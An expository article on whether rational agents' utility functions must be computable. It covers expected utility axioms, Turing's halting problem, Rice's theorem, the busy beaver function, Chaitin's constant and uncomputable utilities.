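# Computability and rational choice: the halting problem, uncomputable numbers and utility functions

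## Utility functions, programs and the question of whether one must fit the other

Decision theory studies how an agent, usually a person, ought to choose given what she believes and wants. Its standard version, expected utility theory, describes an ideal agent who assigns a number to every outcome she cares about and picks the option with the highest average, weighted by probability. Computability theory, a branch of mathematical logic, studies which functions a computer program could compute given unlimited time and memory. Its founding results date from 1936, when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that some precisely stated problems have no general method of solution.

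Computability bears on rational choice because the ideal agent's numbers form a function, the utility function, and no program can compute some utility functions. People disagree about what follows from this, partly because two different claims are easy to confuse. Saying that no program computes a function means that even a machine with unlimited resources could not compute it. This differs from saying that people and existing machines cannot find a particular value in practice, which is true of many computable functions because their programs run too slowly to be useful.

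### Preferences, outcomes and lotteries

Expected utility theory starts from an agent's comparisons between outcomes. An outcome is a result she cares about, described in as much detail as the decision requires. She prefers one outcome to another when she judges it more desirable, and she is indifferent when she judges them equally desirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two basic conditions on these judgments. Completeness means that she can compare any two options. Transitivity means that if she ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then she ranks C at least as high as A. An agent who violates transitivity can lose money. If she prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, she may swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to get A back, which leaves her with the option she started with and less money.

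If there are finitely many options and her preferences meet both conditions, she can list the options from worst to best, and any numbers that increase along the list will represent her ranking. These numbers represent only the order of her preferences, but choices under risk also depend on how much better one outcome is than another. To capture this, Frank Ramsey in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 used lotteries, which are options that yield given outcomes with given probabilities.

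Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. She can choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities. The lottery becomes more attractive as the chance of Cardiff rises, and when that chance reaches 3/4 she no longer minds which option she gets. Bangkok's utility is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has 1, Bangkok has 3/4. This equals the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4).

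The example assumes that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms if and only if she has a utility function, which is an assignment of numbers to outcomes such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. The axioms are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that whenever B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Independence requires that if she likes B at least as much as A, she also likes a mixture of B and a third prize at least as much as a mixture of A and that prize at the same odds.

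Both added axioms, continuity and independence, have critics. Many people say they would not accept any chance of losing their life for ten dollars, which would violate continuity, though they would presumably cross a street, at some small risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill. People's actual choices are stronger evidence against independence. Maurice Allais introduced the best-known counterexample in the 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, which uses lotteries similar to his, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a hundred-ticket lottery in which one ticket pays nothing, 33 pay $2,500 and 66 pay $2,400. When those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the option with 33 tickets that pay $2,500. No utility function represents both choices, at least if the outcomes differ only in money.

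The theorem also assumes that the agent is given the probabilities. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit has only weather statistics and her own judgment of how far they apply that day. In 1954 Leonard Savage addressed such cases by replacing lotteries with acts, whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. He gave axioms on preferences among acts from which both a probability function and a utility function follow.

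### How much of the scale is real

Utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would represent the traveller's preferences equally well. They are the old numbers multiplied by 4, plus 1, and Bangkok is still three quarters of the way up. In general, multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number and adding the same number to each gives a function that represents the same preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), compares this with Celsius and Fahrenheit, two scales for temperature.

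Other changes do alter the advice. The encyclopedia's entry on expected utility itself, also titled *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, describes a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She may end up wet, dry but burdened with the umbrella, or dry without it. The table gives the entry's first set of utilities, the same set doubled with 3 added to each, and the entry's second set, which keeps the order of the three outcomes but changes the gaps between them.

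| Utilities | Wet | Dry, burdened | Dry, free | Expected utility of taking the umbrella | Expected utility of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| First set, doubled, plus 3 | 3 | 13 | 23 | 13 | 11 |
| Second set | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4.4 |

On the first two rows the walker should take the umbrella, and on the third she should leave it at home. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore reflect her preferences, but the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. She has a family of equally good utility functions, so anyone who asks whether "her utility function" is computable has to decide which members of the family the question is about.

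### What the function represents, and what the theory idealises

The theorem implies that an agent with orderly preferences can be described by a utility function, but not that anything inside her corresponds to it. Some decision theorists hold that utility is a real psychological quantity, such as strength of desire. Others, including most contemporary economists of the formal school, treat it as a convenient way to write down preferences. Elliott (2026) makes a similar distinction for probabilities in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. On what he calls constructivism, preferences are fundamental and the numbers represent patterns in them, while on realism the numbers represent something in the mind that helps to cause the preferences.

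Even a realist need not suppose that people choose by calculating expected utility. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory*, expected utility theory is a way to assess the results of decision procedures, not a decision procedure itself. Rational agents act as if they maximise expected utility, but they can satisfy every axiom of the theory without having the concept.

Completeness alone is a demanding requirement. To satisfy it, an agent must judge whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty, and must compare every other pair of options in the theory's domain. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires this much. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that an agent be able to fill any gaps in her preferences without breaking the other rules. There are also very many options to compare,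 because any mixture of two lotteries counts as another lottery and, strictly, an outcome describes the entire world the agent is in. In practice, people leave out most of that description because most of it stays the same whatever they do.

The other large idealisation concerns reasoning, since none of the axioms mentions time, memory or the effort of thinking. Expected utility theory commonly treats a proposition as a set of possibilities, so two descriptions that cover exactly the same possibilities count as one proposition. The ideal agent must therefore give them the same probability, even if a mathematician would need a century to prove that they coincide. Because the theory sets a standard for choice, it is unsurprising that people fall short of it, and their doing so is not by itself an objection.

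### Programs and computable functions

In mathematics, a function pairs every input with exactly one output, but it need not come with a method for finding that output. Addition of whole numbers has such a method, which most people learn at school. They write one number under the other, add the digits in the right-hand column, write down the last digit of the result, carry the rest, and move one column to the left. These short instructions give the right answer for infinitely many pairs of numbers, and following them always takes a finite number of steps.

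Logicians call a procedure of this kind an effective method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), such a method must have a finite number of exact instructions, produce a correct result after finitely many steps, and be something a human being could carry out with pencil and paper, at least in principle, without any insight or ingenuity. Turing replaced this informal description with an exact one. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with an unlimited supply of tape. It reads and writes symbols on the tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of rules. A program is a finite set of instructions for such a machine. It computes a function if, for every input, it prints the right output and stops. A function is computable if some program computes it.

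The definition of computability sets no time limit. For example, the truth-table test decides whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is true whatever the truth or falsity of its parts. The test is an effective method, but it is impractical by hand once a formula has more than a few variables, because each new variable doubles the number of cases. A function is tractable if an agent could compute it with the time and memory she could actually have, and many computable functions are not tractable.

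Utilities are real numbers, so they may have endless decimal expansions that no program could finish printing. A program computes such a number if it can give its value to whatever precision the user requests. Pi and every fraction are computable in this sense.

The Church-Turing thesis states that whenever an effective method exists for finding the values of a function, some Turing machine computes that function. No one can prove this as a theorem, because "effective method" is an informal notion, but the evidence for it is strong. Church started from the repeated substitution of symbols rather than Turing's imaginary tape, yet his definition picked out the same functions of whole numbers. Kurt Gödel, who had found Church's proposal thoroughly unsatisfactory, accepted the thesis after seeing Turing's analysis. The thesis is narrower than people often suppose, because it concerns what a human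 "computer", which in 1936 meant a person who did sums for a living, could achieve by rote. Anyone who claims that a brain, or the physical universe, does only what a Turing machine can do needs a further premise.

Some functions are uncomputable because there are more functions than programs. One can list all the programs in order, but Georg Cantor's work of 1874 implies that no such list can include every function from whole numbers to whole numbers. A specific example of an uncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it eventually stops.

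### The dispute

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), an essay on the forum LessWrong, addresses whether a utility function must be computable. Its author, Abram Demski, works in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it is to be a rational agent. He describes a position he calls reductive utility, which holds that a rational agent's beliefs are about worlds, each a complete physical configuration of the universe, and that its preferences come from a computable utility function that assigns a real number to each world. If a world is written as an infinite string of 0s and 1s recording which of the basic statements about it are true, then computability requires a program that takes the string and a margin of error, prints a fraction within that margin of the world's utility, and halts.

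Demski describes this position in order to reject it, and he admits that he may be attacking a straw man, since he could not recall anyone defending it in print. In a later comment he said that another researcher's remarks, from around 2019, had prompted the essay. He also conceded that he had combined the computability requirement with separate points about worlds and events, and had set up "a false dichotomy for illustration". Some of those who replied to the essay did defend versions of the view, while others thought Demski had been too kind to it. One commenter found the requirement absurd and called it "a confusion born from not understanding what computability means in practice".

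Each side tends to think its position hardly needs argument. Those who hold that utility functions must be computable see a utility function as something an agent uses. She has to evaluate her options somehow, and if her brain does nothing that a program could not do, it is hard to see what it would mean for her to have uncomputable preferences. Opponents hold that a utility function represents what the agent wants, and that wanting something is different from being able to check whether one has it. Someone may want a search with no time limit to succeed eventually, and understand what she is hoping for, even though she could not learn by waiting that it never will. Opponents grant that computable preferences would be convenient, but they do not take this as evidence that her preferences are computable.

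If an agent distinguishes only finitely many worlds, a program for its utility function could simply be a table listing each world with its utility, as a participant in the LessWrong discussion *Does the Utility Function Halt?* observed. This works as long as a program can approximate every utility in the table, which the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms do not guarantee. With infinitely many worlds, no finite table can list them all, so the program would need a rule for calculating each world's utility.

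## The halting problem and what it forbids

A utility function can be clearly defined even though no program can compute it. Suppose each world contains one program and nothing else of interest, and an agent values the world at 1 if the program eventually stops and at 0 if it runs forever. Every world then has a definite utility, but no program can compute it for every world, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

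### Why no program decides halting

A program is a finite piece of text, so a program can take the text of any program as input, including its own. The usual modern proof that the halting problem is undecidable uses this fact to derive a contradiction from a supposed solution. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) sets out the proof in a paragraph.

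Assume that a programmer has a decider. This is a program that takes any program p and any input x, always stops, and correctly outputs "halts" or "never halts" for p running on x. With the decider as a component, she writes a new program, q, which takes a program p as its input and works as follows:

1. It runs the decider on the question of whether p halts when p's input is its own text.
2. If the decider outputs "halts", q goes into an endless loop.
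3. If the decider outputs "never halts", q stops at once.

Adding a loop and a stop to an existing program is easy, so if the decider exists, q exists too. Suppose the programmer runs q on its own text. The decider must first classify q running on q. If it outputs "halts", q loops forever, and if it outputs "never halts", q stops, so the decider is wrong in both cases. This contradicts the assumption that it is right about every program, so no such decider exists.

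The construction also shows how any real attempt at a decider must fail. It might answer wrongly or never answer, so building q from it and running q on its own text has three possible outcomes.

| The attempt's output about q running on q | What q does | How the attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| "Halts" | Loops forever | Wrong answer |
| "Never halts" | Stops | Wrong answer |
| Nothing, because the attempt runs forever | Never gets past its first step | No answer |

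More time, more memory or a better programmer would not help, because every improved attempt has its own q. But each q is guaranteed to be a counterexample only to the attempt it was built from, and a different program may classify it correctly. The halting problem is also undecidable for programs that start on a blank tape, because a programmer can write any input into the program's text.

### What Turing proved in 1936

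Textbooks usually credit this theorem to Turing's 1936 paper, but the word "halt" does not occur there. As Hamkins and Nenu point out, Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a real number. He called a machine "circle-free" if it prints infinitely many digits, and the first problem he proved unsolvable was telling which machines are circle-free.

His method was a version of Cantor's diagonal argument. If a program could recognise the circle-free machines, another program could go through all machines in order and list only those. It could then print a sequence of 0s and 1s whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first listed machine's sequence, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second's, and so on. The machine printing this sequence would itself be circle-free, so it would be on the list, say in fiftieth place. The fiftieth digit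 of its sequence would then have to differ from itself.

From this Turing derived a result much closer to the modern one, that no program can decide whether a given machine will ever print the symbol 0. Suppose such a decider existed. For any machine, one can make a version that prints some other symbol in place of its first 0, another that does so for its first two 0s, and so on. The original machine prints infinitely many 0s exactly when all these versions still print a 0. With the decider, one can write a program that checks the versions in turn and prints a 0 only if it finds one that never prints a 0. Applying the decider to this checking program would then determine whether the original machine prints infinitely many 0s. The same argument works for 1s, and together the two answers would determine whether the machine is circle-free, which Turing had already shown to be impossible.

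Printing and halting are nearly the same problem, because it is easy to change a program so that it prints a special symbol just before it stops. Hamkins and Nenu conclude that Turing "essentially proved" the halting theorem. The proof that involves running a program on itself appears in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook, and Martin Davis introduced the phrase "halting problem" in 1958.

### What a program's run can confirm

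It is easier to confirm that a program halts than that it runs forever. Anyone who runs a program that halts will see it stop if they wait long enough. But a program that has not stopped after a billion steps may still stop later, or it may run forever.

An observer who keeps a full record of a machine's run can detect some endless runs. If the machine returns to exactly the same state, with the same symbols on its tape and its reading head in the same place, it will repeat itself forever. The hard cases are programs that run forever without repeating. Hamkins and Nenu give the example of a program that searches through larger and larger numbers for twin primes, which are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such pairs. If there are not, the program will search new numbers forever after finding the last pair.

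A proof can sometimes show that a program never stops, which watching it run cannot do. For example, a program that looks for an even number with an odd square will never stop, since the square of an even number is always even. But no mechanical method can supply a correct proof for every program that runs forever. If one could, a person could take any program and run it while also running the method to search for a proof that it never stops. Either the program would stop or the search would succeed, so she would always get an answer. She would then have a halting decider, which cannot exist.

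### Guesses that become right without notice

No program decides halting, but a simple one makes guesses that are eventually right. Given a program p, it prints "never" and then runs p one step at a time. If p stops, it prints "halts" as its new guess. The guessing program revises its guess at most once, and the guess is wrong only if p will halt but hasn't yet.

A function is limit-computable if some program produces, for each input, a sequence of guesses that changes only finitely often and settles on the right value. The program need not signal when it has reached its final guess. For the halting problem, a guess of "halts" is always final, but a guess of "never" may still change. A person who has to act on Friday can use Friday's guess, but she has no general way to calculate how long to wait before she can trust a guess of "never". If a program could calculate a safe waiting time for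 every program p, she could solve the halting problem by running p for that long.

Even programs of this kind cannot solve some problems, including Turing's original circle-free problem of deciding whether a machine prints infinitely many digits. This problem is strictly harder than the halting problem and is not limit-computable, so no strategy works for every machine. For example, a program could guess "finitely many" whenever the machine has printed nothing for a while and "infinitely many" whenever it prints again, but on some machines these guesses would alternate forever.

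### Valuing programs by what they do

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that many other questions about programs are as undecidable as halting, such as whether a program ever prints a particular name or gives the right answer to every sum. Rice's theorem covers properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, meaning which inputs it stops on and what it outputs for each. If at least one program has such a property and at least one lacks it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

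The proof reduces the halting problem to each of these questions. Let Idle be a program that never halts on any input, and suppose that Idle lacks the property in question while some other program, r, has it. To find out whether a program p halts, we can build a combined program that first runs p and, if p halts, runs r on the combined program's input. If p halts, the combined program behaves exactly like r and has the property. If p runs forever, it behaves exactly like Idle and lacks the property. A program that could test for the property would therefore solve the halting problem. If Idle has the property, the same argument works with an r that lacks it.

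The theorem also applies to real-valued functions, including utility functions. Suppose a computable function assigns a real number to every program and depends only on the program's behaviour. If it gave Idle the value 0 and r the value 1, a program could approximate the value of the combined program to within 1/4, and so determine whether p halts. The same argument works for any two different values if the error is less than half the gap between them. The function must therefore give every program the same value. If someone values programs only by what they do, and is not indifferent between all of them, no program can compute that person's utility function.

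Valuing a program by its results involves two functions, one from programs to outcomes and one from outcomes to utilities. Suppose an agent assigns 1 to a program that stops and prints a correct map, 1/2 to a program that stops and prints anything else, and 0 to a program that never stops. If she can recognize a correct map, her utility function on outcomes is easily computable, but the function from programs to outcomes is not computable. An argument from Rice's theorem that her utility function is uncomputable therefore applies only to her utility function on programs, and gives no reason to doubt that the one on outcomes is computable.

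The theorem also leaves her several ways to choose among programs. She can care about things besides behaviour in Rice's sense, such as speed, since a program can easily check whether another one prints a correct map within a million steps. She can consider only programs written in a form that guarantees they stop, and run each one to find its outcome. Or she can settle for a provisional value, which starts at 0 and changes to the utility of the output if the program stops. This makes the values in the example limit-computable, but the provisional value never comes with a margin of error.

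### One question and infinitely many

All of these theorems concern a single program that has to answer infinitely many questions. Whether any particular program halts is always computable, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the correct answer, even if nobody knows which.

A bet on Antihydra, a small Turing machine that researchers identified in June 2024, illustrates the point. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a page kept by an online community that studies such machines, nobody has proved whether Antihydra halts. The question resembles the Collatz problem, which asks whether repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. Suppose an agent is offered a bet in which she wins £30 if Antihydra ever halts and loses £10 if it never does, and her utility is the money she gains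 or loses.

Accepting is worth 30 if Antihydra halts and −10 if it does not, and declining is worth 0. The best choice given the facts is computable, because either a program that prints "accept" or one that prints "decline" outputs it. The agent does not know which program is correct, but she can use expected utility theory to choose under this uncertainty. If her probability that Antihydra halts is P, accepting has an expected utility of 30P − 10(1 − P), or 40P − 10, so she should accept only if P is above 1/4. Probabilistic arguments, which treat the machine's steps as random, suggest that Antihydra almost certainly never halts. If she finds these arguments persuasive, she should decline.

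For any finite set of bets on whether particular machines halt, some program gets every bet right. Ten bets have 1,024 possible lists of answers, and a short program can print each list, so one of those 1,024 programs is correct. The problem becomes uncomputable when a bookmaker offers a bet on every program. No program can accept every winning bet and reject every losing one, and if all the answers were written as the digits of a real number, no program could approximate that number to every requested precision.

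Every program meant to handle all the bets fails on some bet, namely the one on the q built from that program. It does not follow that there is a single bet on which every program fails. Someone who calls the question of whether Antihydra halts "uncomputable" makes this mistake, as does someone who infers that an agent's utility function is uncomputable merely because the agent cares whether it halts.

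### The busy beaver function

The busy beaver function shows the same contrast between single values and a whole function. The size of a Turing machine depends on its number of states, the different conditions it can be in as it reads its tape. Only finitely many two-symbol machines have n states. Some of them never halt when started on a blank tape. The busy beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any of the rest. Tibor Radó introduced it in 1962 as a simple example of an uncomputable function.

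The first value, S(1), is 1, because a one-state machine that does not stop at its first step moves to another blank square in the same state and repeats that step forever. The next three values are 6, 21 and 107. The value for five states is 47,176,870, and its history illustrates the difference between confirming that a machine halts and confirming that it does not. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this was the maximum required showing that every five-state machine still running after that many steps would run forever, which took another 35 years.

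By 2023 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, had reduced the problem to about 30 machines. Xu (2024) proved in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* that one of the hardest never halts. That year a contributor who uses the name mxdys completed a proof covering all the machines, which established the first new busy beaver value in over 40 years. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) report in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that the proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. They checked it with Coq, software that verifies every step of a proof.

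No program computes S. If one did, we could decide whether any n-state machine halts by computing S(n) and running the machine for that many steps. A machine still running after that would never halt. An upper bound on S(n) would work too, so no computable function stays above S for every n. But S is limit-computable. A program can run all the n-state machines in parallel and record the longest run that has ended so far. Because there are finitely many machines, this record changes only finitely often, and it eventually equals S(n). For five-state machines, people found the longest run in 1989, but nobody knew it was the longest until 2024.

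For six states, only lower bounds on S(6) are available, and they are too large to write in ordinary notation. Mathematicians write 10↑↑3 for a tower of three tens, 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, which is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. A machine found in 2022 runs for more than 10↑↑15 steps. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), carving a digit into every atom in the cosmos would not be enough to write that number down. In June 2025 mxdys raised the bound to a tower of over 11 million tens, then raised it again nine days later. The latest bound shows that S(6) is larger than the last of three towers. The first tower has eight tens, and each of the other two has as many tens as the value of the tower before it.

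The list of six-state machines whose halting remains open is short and shrinking. It had 1,214 entries at the end of February 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly digest *TMBR* (2026), and 608 on 30 October, counting equivalent machines once. Antihydra is on the list, so nobody can prove the value of S(6) without solving its Collatz-like problem.

For machines with enough states, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot determine the busy beaver value. These are the axioms of set theory known as ZF, usually together with the axiom of choice, which makes no difference here. One can build a machine that works through every proof in ZF and halts only if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts. But Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so ZF cannot prove that the machine never halts. Nor can ZF prove the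 busy beaver value for machines of that size. If it could prove that the value was k, it could also prove that the machine was still running after k steps, and therefore that the machine never halts.

Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) described the first explicit machine whose halting ZF cannot settle, in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*. It had 7,910 states and relied on a result by Harvey Friedman whose proof he has not published. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists a 432-state machine from August 2025, followed by four new records between 11 and 21 October 2026, two of them found with the help of ChatGPT. The smallest machine now has 215 states. Since the proof of S(5) uses nothing beyond ZF, the first value that ZF cannot prove lies between S(6) and S(215). In his 2020 survey, *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, Aaronson asked whether ZF already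 cannot prove the value of S(20). After the 2025 records for six states, he wrote in a comment on his post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should lower his guess.

Even so, S(215) is an ordinary integer, and a fairly short program outputs it. The program simulates the 215-state machine with the longest finite run, counts the steps, and prints the total when the machine stops. A program like this exists for every n, so each value of S is computable, even if nobody knows which machine to simulate. But no single program can find the right machine for every n.

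Stronger axioms can settle questions that ZF cannot, but they do not remove the difficulty. Suppose a program can list all the axioms of some theory, and the theory proves only true statements about whole numbers. If the theory proved the value of S(n) for every n, a program could compute S by searching through the theory's proofs until it found a proof of the value of S(n). Since no program computes S, every such theory leaves some values unproved. In fact, each such theory can prove only finitely many values of S.

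## Uncomputable real numbers as utilities and probabilities

An agent's utility function can be uncomputable even if she cares about only three outcomes. Utilities are real numbers, and the digits of a single real number can encode the answers to infinitely many questions. If no program can answer all those questions, no program can compute the number, or any utility function that assigns it to an outcome.

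### Numbers that a program can approximate

Avigad and Brattka (2012), in *Computability and analysis*, trace the definition of a computable real number to the French mathematician Émile Borel. Around 1912 he called a number x computable if, for any whole number n, we can obtain a fraction within 1/n of x. He deliberately ignored how long the work would take and required only that each step be unambiguous and end in finite time.

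Pi meets this definition because it equals 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …). The running total is alternately too high and too low, so its error is always smaller than the next term. To find pi to within 1/100, a program can add 200 terms, since the next term, 4/401, is less than 1/100. For any other margin of error, it can calculate in advance how many terms it needs.

In 1936 Turing defined a computable number as one whose digits a machine can print, but in a correction published the next year he switched to approximations. The two definitions cover the same numbers, but no program can turn every approximating program into one that prints digits. Suppose the approximations to a number begin 1/2, 1/2, 1/2. Its first binary digit (the one that counts halves) is still unsettled, because later approximations may fall just above or just below 1/2.

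### Most numbers are uncomputable

Each program computes at most one real number. Since one can list all the programs, one can also list all the computable numbers. Cantor's diagonal argument shows that no list contains every real number, so some real numbers are uncomputable. Almost all real numbers are uncomputable, because the computable ones fit inside intervals of tiny total length. One can cover the first number on the list with an interval half a millionth long, the second with an interval a quarter of a millionth long, and so on, halving the length each time. Together the intervals cover at most a millionth of the line between 0 and 1. Starting with a shorter interval makes this total as small as one likes, so a number picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1 is uncomputable with probability 1.

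This argument gives no reason to think that any particular agent has uncomputable utilities, because nobody acquires her utilities by a random draw from the real line. It also does not identify an uncomputable number. We can construct one by listing all the programs and letting the nth binary digit be 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it runs forever. *Representations of Omega in Number Theory* calls this number tau. A program that approximated tau to any precision could be used to compute all its digits and so solve the halting problem. The difficulty about numbers like 1/2 does not arise for tau, because it affects only numbers whose binary digits can end in an infinite run of 0s or 1s, and the list contains infinitely many programs that halt and infinitely many that don't.

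Tau stores its information wastefully. To find out which of the first million programs halt, it is enough to know how many do, because one can run them all in parallel until that many have stopped, and the rest will never stop. That count fits into 20 binary digits, so 20 digits are enough to compute a million digits of tau.

### Chaitin's constant

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a number, usually written Ω, that stores the same information without this waste. Suppose a person writes a program by tossing a coin, with heads for 1 and tails for 0. She uses a machine on which no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, so she stops as soon as she has a complete program. Her chance of writing a given program of n digits is 1/2ⁿ, or 1/8 for three digits. Ω is the probability that her tosses produce a program that halts, and it equals the sum of these chances over all programs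 that halt. Its value depends on the machine.

A simple procedure approximates Ω from below. It runs all programs in parallel and, whenever one halts, adds the probability of choosing that program at random to a running total. The total never exceeds Ω and gets arbitrarily close to it, but no program can calculate in general how far the total still is from Ω.

To see why, suppose someone knew that the first three binary digits of Ω were 101, so that Ω lay between 0.625 and 0.75. She could wait until the total reached 0.625. Any program of at most three digits that was still running would then never halt, because halting would add at least 0.125 and raise the total to 0.75 or more. In the same way, the first n digits of Ω determine whether each program of up to n digits halts. A program that could approximate Ω to any precision would therefore solve the halting problem.

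In the words of the physicist Charles Bennett, Ω "embodies an enormous amount of wisdom in a very small space". A program can extract the answers encoded in the first n digits, but its running time grows faster than any computable function of n. Someone given 10,000 digits would have a method for settling a vast number of mathematical questions, but could not expect to live long enough for it to finish.

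Ω can also be a probability in a decision problem. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if a program generated by coin tosses halts, and an agent's utility is the number of pounds she receives. The two possible outcomes have computable utilities, 0 and 1, but the ticket's expected utility is Ω. If the ticket is worth more than its price, a program can confirm this by running all possible programs in parallel and adding up the probabilities of those that halt until the total exceeds the price. If the ticket is worth less, the total never reaches the price, and no program can confirm this in every case.

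### The first 64 digits of an uncomputable number

In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, Calude, Dinneen and Shu computed the first 64 binary digits of Ω for one machine. They generated the machine's programs of up to 84 digits and ran each for up to 100 instructions. They then proved that every program still running at that point would run forever. About 3.2 million programs halted, of which 2,559,837 had the full 84 digits.

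Adding up the chances of these programs gave only a lower bound on Ω. Each longer program has a tiny chance, but there are so many that together they might have changed even the first few digits. On this machine, every longer program that halts must start with one of a known set of beginnings. Calude and colleagues counted those beginnings and showed that all the longer programs together add less than 1/2⁶⁸. An addition this small can still change earlier digits by carrying, as adding 1 to 1,999 changes its first digit. They showed that no carry could go past the 65th digit into the first 64, so those 64 were certain.

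This result is compatible with the uncomputability of Ω, which means only that no single program approximates Ω to every precision. A short program can print any particular 64 digits. Calude and colleagues called their method "essentially non-scalable" because it requires a proof, for each program that doesn't halt, that it never will. The standard axioms of set theory can settle only finitely many digits of Ω for any machine, assuming that everything they prove about whole numbers is true. Robert Solovay found a machine for which they cannot settle even one. This is partly because of how the machine defines the number. The same number is also the halting probability of other machines, and the axioms may settle more of its digits when one of those machines is used to define it.

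### Estimates that only rise

Tau and Ω are limits of computable sequences of fractions that keep rising but never pass 1. Turing stated without proof that such a sequence need not have a computable limit, and Ernst Specker proved it in 1949. *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach* (Brattka 2016) describes Specker's construction. In the terms used here, it starts from 0 and adds 1/2ⁿ whenever the nth program on the list halts. Each running total is a fraction, and the limit is tau. Mathematicians now call sequences of this kind Specker sequences.

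The series for pi and a Specker sequence both produce fractions that approach a limit. A program can calculate how many terms of the series for pi are enough for a given precision, but no program can do this for a Specker sequence. The limit of a Specker sequence is still limit-computable, because the estimates eventually come within any margin of error. An agent might therefore have a program that keeps improving its estimate of one of her utilities, and a proof that the estimates converge, even though the utility is uncomputable. For the utility to be computable, a program must also be able to calculate a bound on the remaining error.

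### Three outcomes and one uncomputable utility

The traveller in the earlier example likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms allow Bangkok's utility to be any real number p between 0 and 1, including one that no program computes.

She can choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability q and Amsterdam otherwise. The lottery's expected utility is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q. She prefers Bangkok if q is less than p, and the lottery if q is greater than p. She is never indifferent when q is a fraction, since every fraction is computable and p is not.

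Now suppose that some program could report her preference for every fraction q. Anyone could use it to approximate p:

1. Ask for her preference when q is 1/2. If she prefers Bangkok, p lies between 1/2 and 1, and if she prefers the lottery, p lies between 0 and 1/2.
2. Ask again with q at the midpoint of the interval that contains p, and keep the half in which p lies.
3. Repeat until the interval is as short as required.

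Ten questions would locate p within an interval of length 1/1,024, and each further question would halve that length. This would make p computable, contrary to the assumption. So no program can decide every choice between Bangkok and a lottery over the other two cities, even if the probabilities in every lottery are fractions.

The traveller's actual choices may be much easier. If lotteries state the probability of Cardiff to three decimals, there are only 1,001 of them, from 0.000 to 1.000, and a table can hold her choice for each. For example, let p be the Ω whose digits Calude and colleagues computed. It is about 0.007874997, based on their counts of halting programs, so she likes Bangkok only slightly more than Amsterdam. The table below gives the highest probability of Cardiff at which she still chooses Bangkok.

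| Probabilities of Cardiff on offer | Number of choices | Highest probability at which she chooses Bangkok |
|---|---|---|
| Three decimals | 1,001 | 0.007 |
| Six decimals | 1,000,001 | 0.007874 |
| Nine decimals | 1,000,000,001 | 0.007874996 |
| Every fraction | Infinitely many | There is none, and no program makes every choice correctly |

In each of the first three rows, a program needs only the number in the last column to make all the choices correctly. A computable utility would also work. If Bangkok had a utility of 0.0075 instead of p, all 1,001 choices in the first row would be the same. Lopez-Wild makes the related point in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* that one can write out a suitable utility function explicitly if there are finitely many outcomes and lotteries. But the original theorem concerns preferences over all lotteries. Once Amsterdam's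 utility is set to 0 and Cardiff's to 1, p is the only utility for Bangkok that fits those preferences.

### Why finitely many outcomes are not enough

An agent with finitely many outcomes can therefore have an uncomputable utility function. A table works if the utilities are whole numbers, fractions or numbers like pi, because it can contain a program that approximates each one to any desired precision. It does not work for every real number, since no such program exists for the traveller's utility for Bangkok.

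The participant who proposed the table in *Does the Utility Function Halt?* seems to have noticed a problem, since a later comment calls the claim "not totally correct" because probabilities in the lotteries could be uncomputable. The traveller's preferences do involve such a lottery, as she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p. But excluding such lotteries would not make the claim correct, because the procedure for approximating p used only fractions.

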